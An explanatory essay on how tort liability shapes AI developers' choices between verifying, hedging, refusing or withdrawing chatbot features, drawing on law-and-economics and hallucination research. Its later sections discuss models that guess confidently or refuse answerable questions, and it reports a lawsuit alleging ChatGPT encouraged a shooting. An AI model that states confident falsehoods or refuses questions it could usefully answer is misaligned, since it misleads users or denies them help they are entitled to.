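# Does tort liability make AI developers build more truthful systems or withdraw features?

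## What can a developer be sued for when its AI system says something false?

AI systems such as ChatGPT sometimes make false statements. A false statement can ruin a reputation or persuade a sick person to stay at home, and the person it harms may sue the company that built the system. Tort liability is the duty to pay for harm wrongfully caused to another, and it is enforced through private lawsuits. It compensates victims and gives companies that expect to pay for harm a reason to prevent it, either by building a more accurate system or by withdrawing the feature.

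Large language models, the programs behind these systems, learn statistical patterns from huge collections of text and generate an answer piece by piece, predicting what plausibly comes next. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, explain that this works well for people and events that appear often in the training text, but that for those that appear rarely, the model may make a statistical best guess. One of their examples is Lemley, a law professor at Stanford. An early version of ChatGPT falsely reported a finding that he had misappropriated trade secrets, possibly because he has written academic articles on the subject. A false statement that an AI system generates and presents as fact is called a hallucination. Readers can rarely recognize one from its wording, since the model can support it with invented quotations from invented articles.

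Two companies may be involved in the same answer. The developer builds the AI system, and the operator uses it in its own work or offers it to customers, as an airline does when it puts a chatbot it bought from another company on its website.

### Negligence, strict liability and defects

Under negligence, a defendant is liable only if it took less than reasonable care. A developer would probably be negligent if it released a medical chatbot without ordinary testing, but might not be if it tested thoroughly and still missed an error. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. Scholars disagree about which rule suits AI. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability, partly because it takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders. He concedes that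 most earlier writing on AI liability was hostile to negligence. Sarel's *Restraining ChatGPT* analyzes the choice in terms of developers' and users' economic incentives to take precautions.

Product liability is the law on defective goods, and US courts sort defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle. A design defect affects every unit, and claimants often show it by pointing to a feasible, safer design. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning about a risk that users would not see for themselves.

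Manufacturing defect claims rarely apply to chatbots, because the fault usually lies in a model that all users share. A design defect claim fits better. In Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), two lawyers at White & Case wrote that plaintiffs may argue that a system is defective because it predictably generates harmful falsehoods. The plaintiff would then look for a feasible alternative design. Henderson and colleagues examine options that include a system that only quotes its sources, one that retrieves documents before it answers, and one that gives no answer when it lacks the knowledge, though only some of these would give users more correct answers.

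### Who can sue

A person whom an AI system falsely describes can sue its developer for defamation. In US law, according to the White & Case lawyers' article in Bloomberg Government, the plaintiff has to prove that the statement was factual, false, harmful to their reputation and communicated to somebody else, and that the defendant was at fault and a loss followed. Fault is the difficult element to prove. A private individual generally has to show at least negligence, while a public figure has to show actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A language model has no state of mind for a court to examine, so the court looks at how the company designed, trained and deployed the model, and at what it did after somebody complained. The lawyers think courts will probably treat a failure to act after notice as evidence of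 recklessness. If they are right, developers have a strong reason to respond to complaints person by person, which won't necessarily make the system more accurate about anybody else.

In 2023, people in the US began suing AI developers over false statements made by their systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes two such suits. A radio host alleged that ChatGPT had defamed him, and another man alleged that Microsoft's Bing had mixed facts about him with facts about a similarly named person who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy.

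A user who believed a false answer can bring different claims depending on the loss. If the user lost money, the usual claim is negligent misrepresentation, which applies when a business carelessly supplies false information and the recipient loses money by reasonably relying on it. If the user was physically injured, they can plead ordinary negligence or product liability. In a suit against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In such cases, developers will probably argue that the user's reliance was unreasonable because the screen told them to check the answer.

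US negligence law also compensates people much more readily for physical injury than for lost money or distress. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty of care where a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. He would also let a plaintiff reach the jury without further proof of carelessness when a model is plainly less safe than people may legitimately expect.

A chatbot's false answer can also hurt someone who never used the system, if a user acts on it. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot for a dose, receives a wrong one and gives it to a patient. To hold the developer liable, the patient has to show that it owed a duty to a stranger and that the nurse's own decision did not break the chain of causation. Similar problems arise when the user means to do harm. A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT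 encouraged it. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Her case is about encouragement more than falsehood, but a developer could raise much the same defence against the nurse's patient.

Users accept terms of service and see any warnings the developer displays. A person defamed by the system's answer has agreed to nothing and may never learn that the conversation took place, and the patient is in much the same position. Contract terms and warnings therefore protect the developer mainly against claims by users. To reduce the risk of claims by others, the developer has to change what the system generates.

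### Section 230 and text that a system writes itself

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops American courts from treating an online service, such as a search engine or social network, as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. The protection does not cover content that the service helped to create, and many courts ask whether the service "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Roommates.com, a site for people seeking flatmates. A federal appeals court held the site immune for what users typed into an open text box, but not for search and email tools that the site had designed to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

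Whether immunity covers a chatbot's answers is disputed. Defenders of immunity argue that a model draws on other people's text and generates nothing until a user prompts it, much like a search engine that displays snippets or completes a query, both of which courts have protected. Opponents reply that the program composes the sentences. I think most readers of the cases would agree that the opponents have the stronger argument about hallucinations, because if an accusation appears in no source, nobody else wrote it. The defenders' argument is stronger when a system faithfully repeats a falsehood from somebody's website.

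Judges and companies have so far leaned toward the view that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. According to GZERO Media, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during a Supreme Court argument. An interviewee told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, had not invoked the section in a case against it. The interviewee added that the protection "almost certainly" does not extend to AI-generated content, though no court had settled the point. Some lawyers find a simple yes or no unsatisfying. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes law professor Eric Goldman suggesting that courts could treat the model and the user who prompts it as "some kind of co-creators", and also reports a call for a new immunity specific to AI.

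Scholars quoted by the Congressional Research Service place AI products on a spectrum, with retrieval search engines more likely to be protected by Section 230 and "creative" engines less likely. A developer that wants this protection therefore has some reason to make its system quote sources and write less of its own text. Even a good Section 230 defence may now cost more, because in August 2026 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal of immunity. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises the decision for making early dismissal harder to obtain.

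### The European directive

The European Union imposes strict liability for defective products, and Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 law, extends it to software. Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and AI developers count as manufacturers (European Parliament and Council, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026).

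The same recital that includes AI systems also states that information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of e-books or media files. A chatbot's answer is arguably information that a product generates. An injured user will argue that the software is defective because it gives dangerous advice, and can cite another recital, which keeps a manufacturer liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The developer will reply that the complaint is about information, not the software. Much of the directive's effect on false answers depends on which argument the courts accept.

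Its list of harms is closed:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property that serves only professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally.

The directive does not cover damage to reputation or pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury to body, property or data. A user who made a bad investment on a chatbot's advice therefore has no claim under it. National law continues to govern both kinds of harm. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, which would also have excluded the two publishing companies that won an injunction against Google in Munich over its AI-written search summaries, a case that Techdirt's *liability* page covers.

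When the directive covers an injury, the manufacturer has few ways to avoid liability. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Contract terms cannot exclude or cap liability to the injured person. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works.

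Manufacturers keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state removes it. That defence seems unlikely to succeed for hallucination, because the problem is so well known. Developers that improve their systems get more help from another provision, under which releasing a better version does not, on its own, make the older one defective.

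The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Earlier products stay under the 1985 law, although an update that substantially modifies software can bring that software under the new directive. Member states must write the rules into national law. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The new German rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).

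A companion law, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped claimants who rely on national fault rules. Its main tools were a rebuttable presumption that the AI system caused the damage and a power for courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). The Commission dropped the proposal in its 2025 work programme, and the formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, and the centre-right answered that the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, was enough (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

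### Truthful systems and honest ones

A system is truthful if what it states is true, and honest if its own information supports what it states. A system whose training data end before a drug recall may keep recommending the drug, which is honest but false. A system may also give a date it has no grounds for and happen to be right, in which case the answer is true but not honest.

Defamation and misrepresentation both require a false statement, so a developer can be sued even if its system is honest but has bad information. Honesty may help the developer show reasonable care, especially if the system signals when it has little information. The number of false statements is a poor measure of a system's honesty or truthfulness, because a system that declined every question would make none and teach its users nothing. To tell whether liability has improved a system, one also has to count the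 correct answers that users still receive.

### Five responses

A developer that expects to pay for false statements can do any of the following, and often several at once.

- Improve accuracy. The system might retrieve documents and compare a draft answer with them before the user sees it. Checking a statement against sources, before or after the system gives it, is called verification.
- Abstain or hedge. Asked whether a named private person has a criminal record, a system that abstains answers that it does not know. A system that hedges gives an answer and weakens it with qualifications, for instance that the record may belong to someone else of the same name.
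- Warn. A line under the chat window can tell users that answers may contain errors. The White & Case lawyers advise companies that disclaimers alone are insufficient.
- Withdraw or geo-restrict. The developer might remove a health feature altogether, block it for some topics or users, or offer it in the United States and withhold it in Germany.
- Shift the cost. JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer, as ActuIA reports. The directive's ban on such terms protects people with an injury that it covers, and lost money is not one.

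## When does economic theory predict a better product, and when no product?

In the standard economic model of accident law, a firm chooses its level of care, meaning how much it spends on avoiding harm each time it does something risky, and its level of activity, meaning how often it does the risky thing. For a chatbot developer, verification is a form of care, and the level of activity is the number of questions its system answers. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) compares the incentives that the two liability rules give to reduce accident losses. His distinction between care and activity explains how a rule can make firms careful and still leave too much or too little of their product on the market.

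### Care and activity

In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) writes the cost of care as x and the probability of an accident as p(x), which falls as the firm spends more on care. If an accident costs its victim h, the total expected cost is x + p(x)h. The best level of care, x*, minimizes this sum.

A strictly liable firm pays for both its care and the harm, so it chooses x*, the level of care that minimizes the total. Under negligence, a firm also chooses x* if courts set the standard of reasonable care there. If it spends x*, it owes nothing when an accident happens, so it gains nothing by spending more. If it spends less, it must also pay for the harm, and its total expected cost is at least x* + p(x*)h.

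Negligence allows more activity than strict liability. Suppose that verifying an answer costs one cent and that a verified answer still causes two cents of harm on average. Each answer then costs the developer three cents under strict liability and one cent under negligence. An answer that earns two cents is profitable under negligence even though it costs society three. Shavell concludes that negligence leads firms to do too much of a risky activity, and that this problem grows with the harm that remains after reasonable care. Polinsky's *Strict Liability versus Negligence in a Market Setting* (1980) extends the comparison to a whole industry, where the choice of rule affects the market price and the number of firms.

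Negligence is also harder for courts to apply than strict liability, because they have to work out what reasonable care was and what the firm actually did, rather than only measure the harm. Shavell points out that if a court cannot observe some part of a firm's care, the negligence standard will not cover it, and the firm has no legal reason to improve it. A court can easily see whether a chatbot retrieves documents before it answers. It would have much more trouble judging thousands of small choices about training data, so only strict liability gives a developer a legal reason to get those right.

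The analysis so far assumes that only the firm can prevent the accident. But a user can also check an answer before relying on it, and has less reason to do so if they expect full compensation. Shavell's remedy is to combine strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, which bars claims by careless victims. This defence makes sense for users but is of little use in defamation cases, because a person whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal usually had no chance to check the answer.

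### One feature, two prices

A developer also has to decide whether to offer a feature at all. Suppose a feature answers questions about named people and earns $1.0m a year. Without verification, it makes 100 harmful false statements a year, each costing its victim $10,000, for a total of $1.0m. Verification would cost $0.3m a year and reduce the false statements to 20, leaving $0.2m of harm.

The developer's choice depends on its liability ratio, L, the legal cost it expects to bear for each dollar of harm that its system causes. L is 1 if every victim recovers in full and there are no legal fees. The feature earns 1.0 − L million dollars without verification and 0.7 − 0.2L million with it. Verification is more profitable once L passes 0.375, and the verified feature loses money once L passes 3.5. In the wide range between those points, liability produces a more accurate feature.

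Now suppose the same feature earns only $0.4m, perhaps because the developer gives it away and earns a little from advertising. The developer still prefers verification once L passes 0.375, but it withdraws the feature once L passes 0.5. The table gives the yearly profit in millions of dollars, with the developer's best choice in the last column of each pair.

| Liability ratio | Earns $1.0m: unverified / verified | Best choice | Earns $0.4m: unverified / verified | Best choice |
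|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 / 0.66 | Leave unverified | 0.20 / 0.06 | Leave unverified |
| 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.61 | Verify | −0.05 / 0.01 | Verify |
| 1 | 0.00 / 0.50 | Verify | −0.60 / −0.10 | Withdraw |
| 4 | −3.00 / −0.10 | Withdraw | −3.60 / −0.70 | Withdraw |

Verification becomes worthwhile when the ratio reaches the cost of verification divided by the harm it prevents (0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375), regardless of revenue. The developer withdraws the feature when the ratio reaches revenue minus the cost of verification, divided by the harm that remains, so this threshold falls quickly as revenue falls. If the feature earned less than $0.375m, the developer would never verify it, but would run it unchecked while the ratio was low and remove it once the ratio rose too high.

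### Uncaptured benefit

Whether withdrawal is a loss depends on what the feature is worth to other people. Suppose the feature that earns the developer $0.4m a year is worth $2.0m a year to users. The other $1.6m is uncaptured benefit, which is value that users or the public get but the developer is not paid for. Running the verified feature costs society $0.5m a year ($0.3m for verification and $0.2m in remaining harm), well below the $2.0m benefit, so the feature is worth having. But at a liability ratio of one, where the developer pays exactly for the harm it does, the developer loses $0.1m a year and withdraws the feature.

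Shavell finds that strict liability gives the right level of activity in a model where only the firm benefits from the activity, so a firm that pays for all the harm weighs all the benefits and harms. This result does not apply to a developer that pays for all the harm but receives a fifth of the benefit. That developer will withdraw features that people would be better off keeping.

Negligence does better here. If a court accepts verification as reasonable care, the developer pays $0.3m to verify, owes nothing for the 20 remaining errors and keeps $0.1m. The feature stays online, but the people harmed by those errors go uncompensated. Part of Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence rests on this economic reasoning. However, negligence can also keep a feature online when it costs more than it is worth, as it would here if users gained only $0.4m in total.

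In *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, John Wentworth argues that strict liability is not a ban. A railway that has to pay for crops burned by its sparks can keep running trains if they are worth more than the crops, and pass the cost to its passengers. He expects that developers held liable for hallucinations would likewise raise prices, that users would pay, and that developers would have a reason to reduce the damage. This works for a paid product whose users value it at more than its full cost, but the argument overlooks benefits the developer can't charge for. When a feature is free, or when much of its value goes to people who never pay, the developer may have no price to raise.

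Vaccine makers also cannot charge everyone who benefits from their product, since a vaccinated child protects other children. A chatbot's correct answer about a contagious disease could likewise protect the user's neighbours, whom the developer cannot charge.

### Lawsuits that never come, and lawsuits that cost too much

Most people harmed by a false statement probably never sue, which lowers the liability ratio. Defendants' legal fees raise it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, report that for every dollar a victim of a product accident receives, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. In one calculation, they assume that each side's legal costs equal a third of the harm. A defendant that loses a case over $10,000 of harm then pays about $13,300 in damages and legal costs, so the liability ratio would be 1.33 if every victim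 sued and won.

With those figures, what the developer does with the feature that earns $0.4m depends on how many victims sue and win. If a quarter do, the ratio is 0.33 and the developer leaves the feature unverified. If a third do, the ratio is 0.44 and the developer verifies it. If half do, the ratio is 0.67 and the developer withdraws it. The share of victims who sue and win matters far less for the feature that earns $1.0m, because the developer verifies that feature at any ratio between 0.375 and 3.5.

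Punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish the defendant, can push the ratio far above one. Wentworth calls them "basically equivalent to bans/requirements", because a firm can no longer pay for the harm and continue. If every victim sued and won five times the harm, the developer would withdraw even the $1.0m feature. Wentworth allows a possible exception for harms that are common but rarely lead to a claim. If only one victim in five sues, and each who sues wins five times the harm, the ratio returns to one, legal fees aside.

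Liability that does not depend on accuracy gives developers a strong extra reason to withdraw a feature but no extra reason to improve it. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, argues that firms that cannot predict their liability cannot tell which safety investments are worth making. He counts 100 punitive awards of at least $100m in the United States by 2008. Suppose the developer of the $1.0m feature expects such awards to cost it $0.5m a year on average, however accurate its system is. Verification does not reduce that cost, so the developer still starts to verify at a ratio of 0.375, but it now withdraws the feature at a ratio of 1.0 instead of 3.5.

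A developer that can't pay full damages may neither improve its product nor withdraw it. A start-up that spends its revenue as it comes in, and never has more than $0.25m that a court could take, would lose at most that amount by ignoring every lawsuit. Verification costs $0.3m, so the start-up would leave even the $0.4m feature online and unchecked, however high its nominal liability. A richer company has more to lose, and one of Wentworth's commenters objects that a single extreme case could bankrupt a firm whose product is worthwhile on average. Insurance changes both calculations, depending on who buys it and how the insurer sets the premium.

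### Reputation, and risks that buyers cannot see

Customers can punish a firm without going to court by taking their business elsewhere. If each dollar of harm also costs the developer 20 cents in lost business, it will verify the $1.0m feature once its liability ratio passes 0.175. The lost business adds to the liability, so strong market pressure can make a lawsuit unnecessary. Sarel raises the possibility that ChatGPT's learning process might make it accurate enough before legal intervention is needed.

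This pressure is much weaker when the victim is not a customer. Polinsky and Shavell compare a pizzeria that gives its customers food poisoning with one whose delivery vans hit pedestrians, and expect only the first to lose much business. They note that Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2bn to $23.6bn in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. They therefore think the case for liability is stronger when firms injure people who are not their customers. Most people defamed by a chatbot are in this position, because the customer is the person who reads the false accusation. US law makes public figures prove actual malice, and the European directive does not cover harm to reputation, so developers may face the least legal pressure over the false statements that lose them the fewest customers.

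Reputation also depends on customers being able to tell a safe product from a dangerous one. In *Product Safety* (a 1992 working paper, published in a journal in 1995), Daughety and Reinganum model a monopolist whose buyers cannot tell the difference. The firm pays for research trials, each of which produces a design with a random risk of injury. After each trial, it either sells that design or pays for another trial. Safer designs cost more to make. Liability law divides the loss from any injury between the firm and the buyer.

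If buyers could see the risk, the safest design would earn the most however the law divided the loss, because buyers would pay less for a product if they expected to bear losses from it. When buyers cannot see the risk, a firm's research may aim for safer or more dangerous designs, depending on how much of the loss the firm bears. Suppose that an injury costs $100 in total, and that a design certain to injure its user is $30 cheaper to make than one that never does. If the firm bears $50 of the loss, more than the $30 it would save, it stops its research once it finds a design that is safe enough. If it bears only $20, risk is profitable, and it stops once it finds a design that is risky enough. Even with high liability, products are less safe on average than they would be if buyers could see the risk.

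Buyers in the model can still learn something from the price. When liability is high, a firm with a safe product can signal its safety by charging little and selling a lot. A firm with a dangerous product would be reluctant to do the same, because every extra sale exposes it to another claim. The developer of a free chatbot can't send this signal because it has no price to cut. Daughety and Reinganum also assume strict liability, no punitive damages and a firm that cannot go bankrupt, so their results fit a large developer better than a start-up.

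### Before launch and after it

A developer can prevent harm by testing its system before release or by correcting it afterwards. Chen and Hua (2012) study firms that can do both. Testing and correction can partly replace each other, since a developer that expects to fix errors quickly after complaints has less to gain from finding them before release. For false statements, correction is a poor substitute for testing because it reaches few of the people who have already read the statement.

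Liability can even discourage firms from addressing risks after they release a product. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, considers a manufacturer that privately learns its product may be harmful. A recall would prevent future injuries, but past victims and their lawyers would also learn from it what had caused the earlier ones. Bayer's cholesterol drug Baycol had attracted no lawsuits before the company recalled it, but nearly 15,000 were filed within a year of the recall. Ben-Shahar shows that heavier liability can therefore make firms recall products too late and too rarely. It also gives them less reason to investigate a suspected risk, because the findings would be less useful to them.

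A developer thinking of removing a health feature is in a similar position. Suppose the feature has already caused $4m of harm, for which almost nobody has sued. If removing it prompted claims for a tenth of that harm, the developer would face $0.4m in claims plus legal fees. It might well keep the feature for a while, even at a loss of $0.1m a year. However, Ben-Shahar assumes that courts cannot find out what the firm knew. They can when a victim has complained in writing, and in a defamation case continued silence may then be the more expensive choice.

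Developers can also wait to launch. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2022) study how liability can delay the entry of new products. In the example, the verified feature that earns $0.4m loses $0.1m a year at a liability ratio of one. If better technology halved the cost of verification in two years, the feature would make $0.05m a year, and the developer would launch it then. Users would go two years without a useful feature and then get an accurate one, whereas a developer facing little liability would have released the unchecked version at once. Such delays are hard to observe because developers don't announce features they haven't launched.

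### The uneasy case for product liability

Polinsky and Shavell doubt that liability to customers is worth its cost for many widely sold products. They count three benefits, each smaller than it looks: safer products, prices that signal risk to buyers, and compensation for the injured. Market pressure and regulation already make firms careful, so only the extra safety counts as a benefit of liability. Many victims already have insurance to compensate them. Polinsky and Shavell also compare using the liability system to using a cash machine that charges $100 for every $100 withdrawn.

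If a product costs $10 to make and causes $1 of harm on average, and the buyer and seller each expect 40 cents of legal costs, the product effectively costs the buyer $11.80. A buyer who values it at $11.50 won't buy it, although society would have gained 50 cents from the sale. If legal costs rise far enough, most buyers give up and the firm withdraws the product. Liability can also improve buying decisions by raising the price of a risky product, but Polinsky and Shavell calculate that this benefit outweighs the distortion from legal costs only if consumers underestimate the risk by more than half or overestimate it by more than 100 per cent. Many chatbot users may well underestimate the risk of a confident false answer by more than half.

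Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that this argument rests on very little evidence. The accident studies that Polinsky and Shavell cite examine what happened when courts moved from negligence toward stricter liability, and none measures how safe products would be without tort liability. Goldberg and Zipursky also deny that markets and regulators work independently of the courts, since a lawsuit may alert journalists and officials to a danger. If liability and regulation do duplicate each other, that is as much a reason to cut regulation as to cut liability. They also think that a person injured by a defective product should be able to hold its maker to account, which neither a fine nor a fall in sales allows her to do.

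In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reply that they never proposed ending liability for all widely sold products. They object that Goldberg and Zipursky call the case for liability easy without discussing its costs or citing any study in which liability reduced accident rates. Both objections seem right. But Goldberg and Zipursky are right that a lack of proof is a weak reason to abolish a body of law when there are so few studies.

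For chatbots, the most important disagreement is over whether lawsuits are needed to expose a product's dangers. Polinsky and Shavell accept that lawsuits can do this, but expect it to matter less for widely sold products, whose problems usually come to light anyway. Car fires happen in public, but a chatbot can give a thousand people the same false answer in private conversations, and without a lawsuit there may be nobody outside the company who can tell how often it happened.

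## When does a penalty for errors make a system check, hedge or refuse?

A developer that keeps a feature online must still decide whether the system should answer each question at once, check the answer first, hedge or decline. A simple scoring rule shows how the best choice changes as the penalty for errors increases.

### The answering threshold

Suppose the developer gains 1 from a right answer, loses L from a wrong one and gets nothing when the system declines. (L now stands for the penalty on one wrong answer, and no longer for the liability ratio.) If an answer has a probability c of being right, giving it is worth c − (1 − c)L on average. That is better than nothing only when

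c > L/(1 + L).

Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses L points and declining to answer scores zero. At L = 1 the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. At L = 3 it needs to be more than 75% confident, and at L = 9 more than 90%. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces this rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested models on a scheme that gave one point for a right answer and deducted eight for a wrong one, and on another that gave eight for a right answer and deducted one for a wrong one. If declining scores zero in these schemes too, the thresholds are 89% and 11%.

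For a developer, L is the liability ratio times the average harm from a wrong answer, divided by what the developer earns from a right one. Suppose a wrong answer does 10 cents of harm on average and a right one earns the developer 1 cent. A liability ratio of 0.3 then gives L = 3. A ratio of one gives L = 10, so the developer gains from answering only when the answer is more than 91% likely to be right. But if a right answer is worth 5 cents in total to everyone who benefits, an answer is worth giving whenever it is more than 67% likely to be right. A developer that doesn't capture the full benefit may therefore decline questions its system could usefully answer, and may also withdraw useful features.

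### One hundred questions

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and is 95% confident in 60 of its answers, 70% confident in 30 and 40% confident in 10. If those confidence levels are accurate, it would get 57, 21 and 4 right, respectively.

With no penalty, the system answers all 100 questions and gives 82 true answers and 18 false ones. At L = 1 it skips the 10 hardest questions, which leaves 78 true answers and 12 false ones. At L = 9 it answers only the 60 easiest, with 57 true and 3 false. The higher penalty removes 15 of the 18 false answers, but users also lose 25 true ones, and it does not make the system any better at answering the questions.

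Now suppose the system can check its answers to the middle group of 30 questions against sources, which raises its chance of being right from 70% to 95%. The last column of the table gives the value of checking one of these answers, before subtracting the cost of the check.

| Penalty L | Confidence needed | True / false answers without verification | Value of verifying one middle-group question |
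|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 82 / 18 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 50% | 78 / 12 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 75% | 57 / 3 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | 57 / 3 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 96% | 0 / 0 | 0 |

While L is below 7/3, the system would answer these questions even without verification. Verification turns a quarter of its answers from wrong to right, and each correction gains 1 and avoids a loss of L, so verifying is worth 0.25(1 + L) per question. This value peaks at about 0.83 when L reaches 7/3. Above that point the system would decline to answer without verification, so verifying is worth the full expected payoff of a verified answer, 0.95 − 0.05L. This falls to zero at L = 19, where the expected loss from the 5% of verified answers that are wrong equals the expected gain from the 95% that are right.

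If verification costs 0.4 per question, the developer pays for it when the penalty L is between 0.6 and 11. Below that range the system guesses, and above it the system declines to answer. At L = 9, the verifying system gives an average of 85.5 true answers and 4.5 false ones, which is more true answers than the system gave with no penalty. Moderate penalties therefore lead to checking and extreme ones to refusal, much like the pattern the economists Viscusi and Moore found in manufacturers' spending on research.

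The better the check, the larger a penalty has to be to count as extreme. Verification would have some value until L reached 99 if it made the system 99% accurate on the middle group, but only until L reached 5.7 if it made the system 85% accurate. Better verification technology therefore widens the range of penalties that lead to better answers.

The table assumes strict liability. Under negligence, if verification counted as reasonable care, the developer would not be liable for the remaining errors. Verification would then be worth 0.95 per question at any penalty above 7/3, and the developer would have no legal reason to make the system decline those questions.

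This illustration uses invented numbers. It assumes that every right answer is equally valuable, that every error is equally costly and that the developer knows the penalty in advance and does not mind risk. It also assumes that the same check works equally well on all 30 questions.

Another assumption is that refusing has no downside, which is rarely true. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a study of legal citation, notes that a wrong citation can lead to court sanctions, while a needless refusal means a lawyer has to spend time looking something up. The most cautious model in that study refused about a quarter of the items that had a correct answer. If each refusal carries a penalty of 0.5 for the developer, perhaps because annoyed users leave, the threshold at L = 1 falls from 50% to 25%, and the system goes back to guessing on the 10 hardest questions.

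### Calibration

The most important assumption is that the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly at OpenAI, compares such a system to a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

A high penalty is much more dangerous for the developer when the system is overconfident. Suppose the system states 95% confidence on the 60 easiest questions but gets only 48 of them (80%) right. At L = 9 it still answers them, and it scores 48 − 108 = −60. It would have scored +30 if 95% of its answers had been right, and zero if it had refused to answer. A developer that discovers this can improve the calibration, raise the threshold or withdraw the feature.

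Many language models are overconfident. Charts reproduced by Kalai and colleagues show that the confidence of GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions after its first stage of training on text, but matched it less closely after further training with rewards (reinforcement learning). In a system that answers from retrieved documents, *CalibraRL* (2026) measured an average gap of 32 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, and the model was more than 80% confident in many of its wrong answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found gaps of 47 to 85 points in ten models from 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, an exceptionally hard test, so the gaps on ordinary questions are probably smaller.

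### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to two stages of development. The first is the initial training on text, which gives a model little basis for predicting facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

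Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests developers use to compare models discourage it. These tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". L in the threshold is therefore zero, so a guess can only help, as on an exam with no negative marking. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit. A developer that selects models by their scores on such tests will tend to choose models that guess.

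A later paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many false answers. If each correct answer earns one point and each error loses one, o4-mini scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

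As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. Under the instructions, a right answer might earn one point, an error lose three and "I don't know" score zero, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. A good model would then guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is large. Kalai and colleagues want these instructions added to the established tests, because developers give less attention to separate tests of hallucination.

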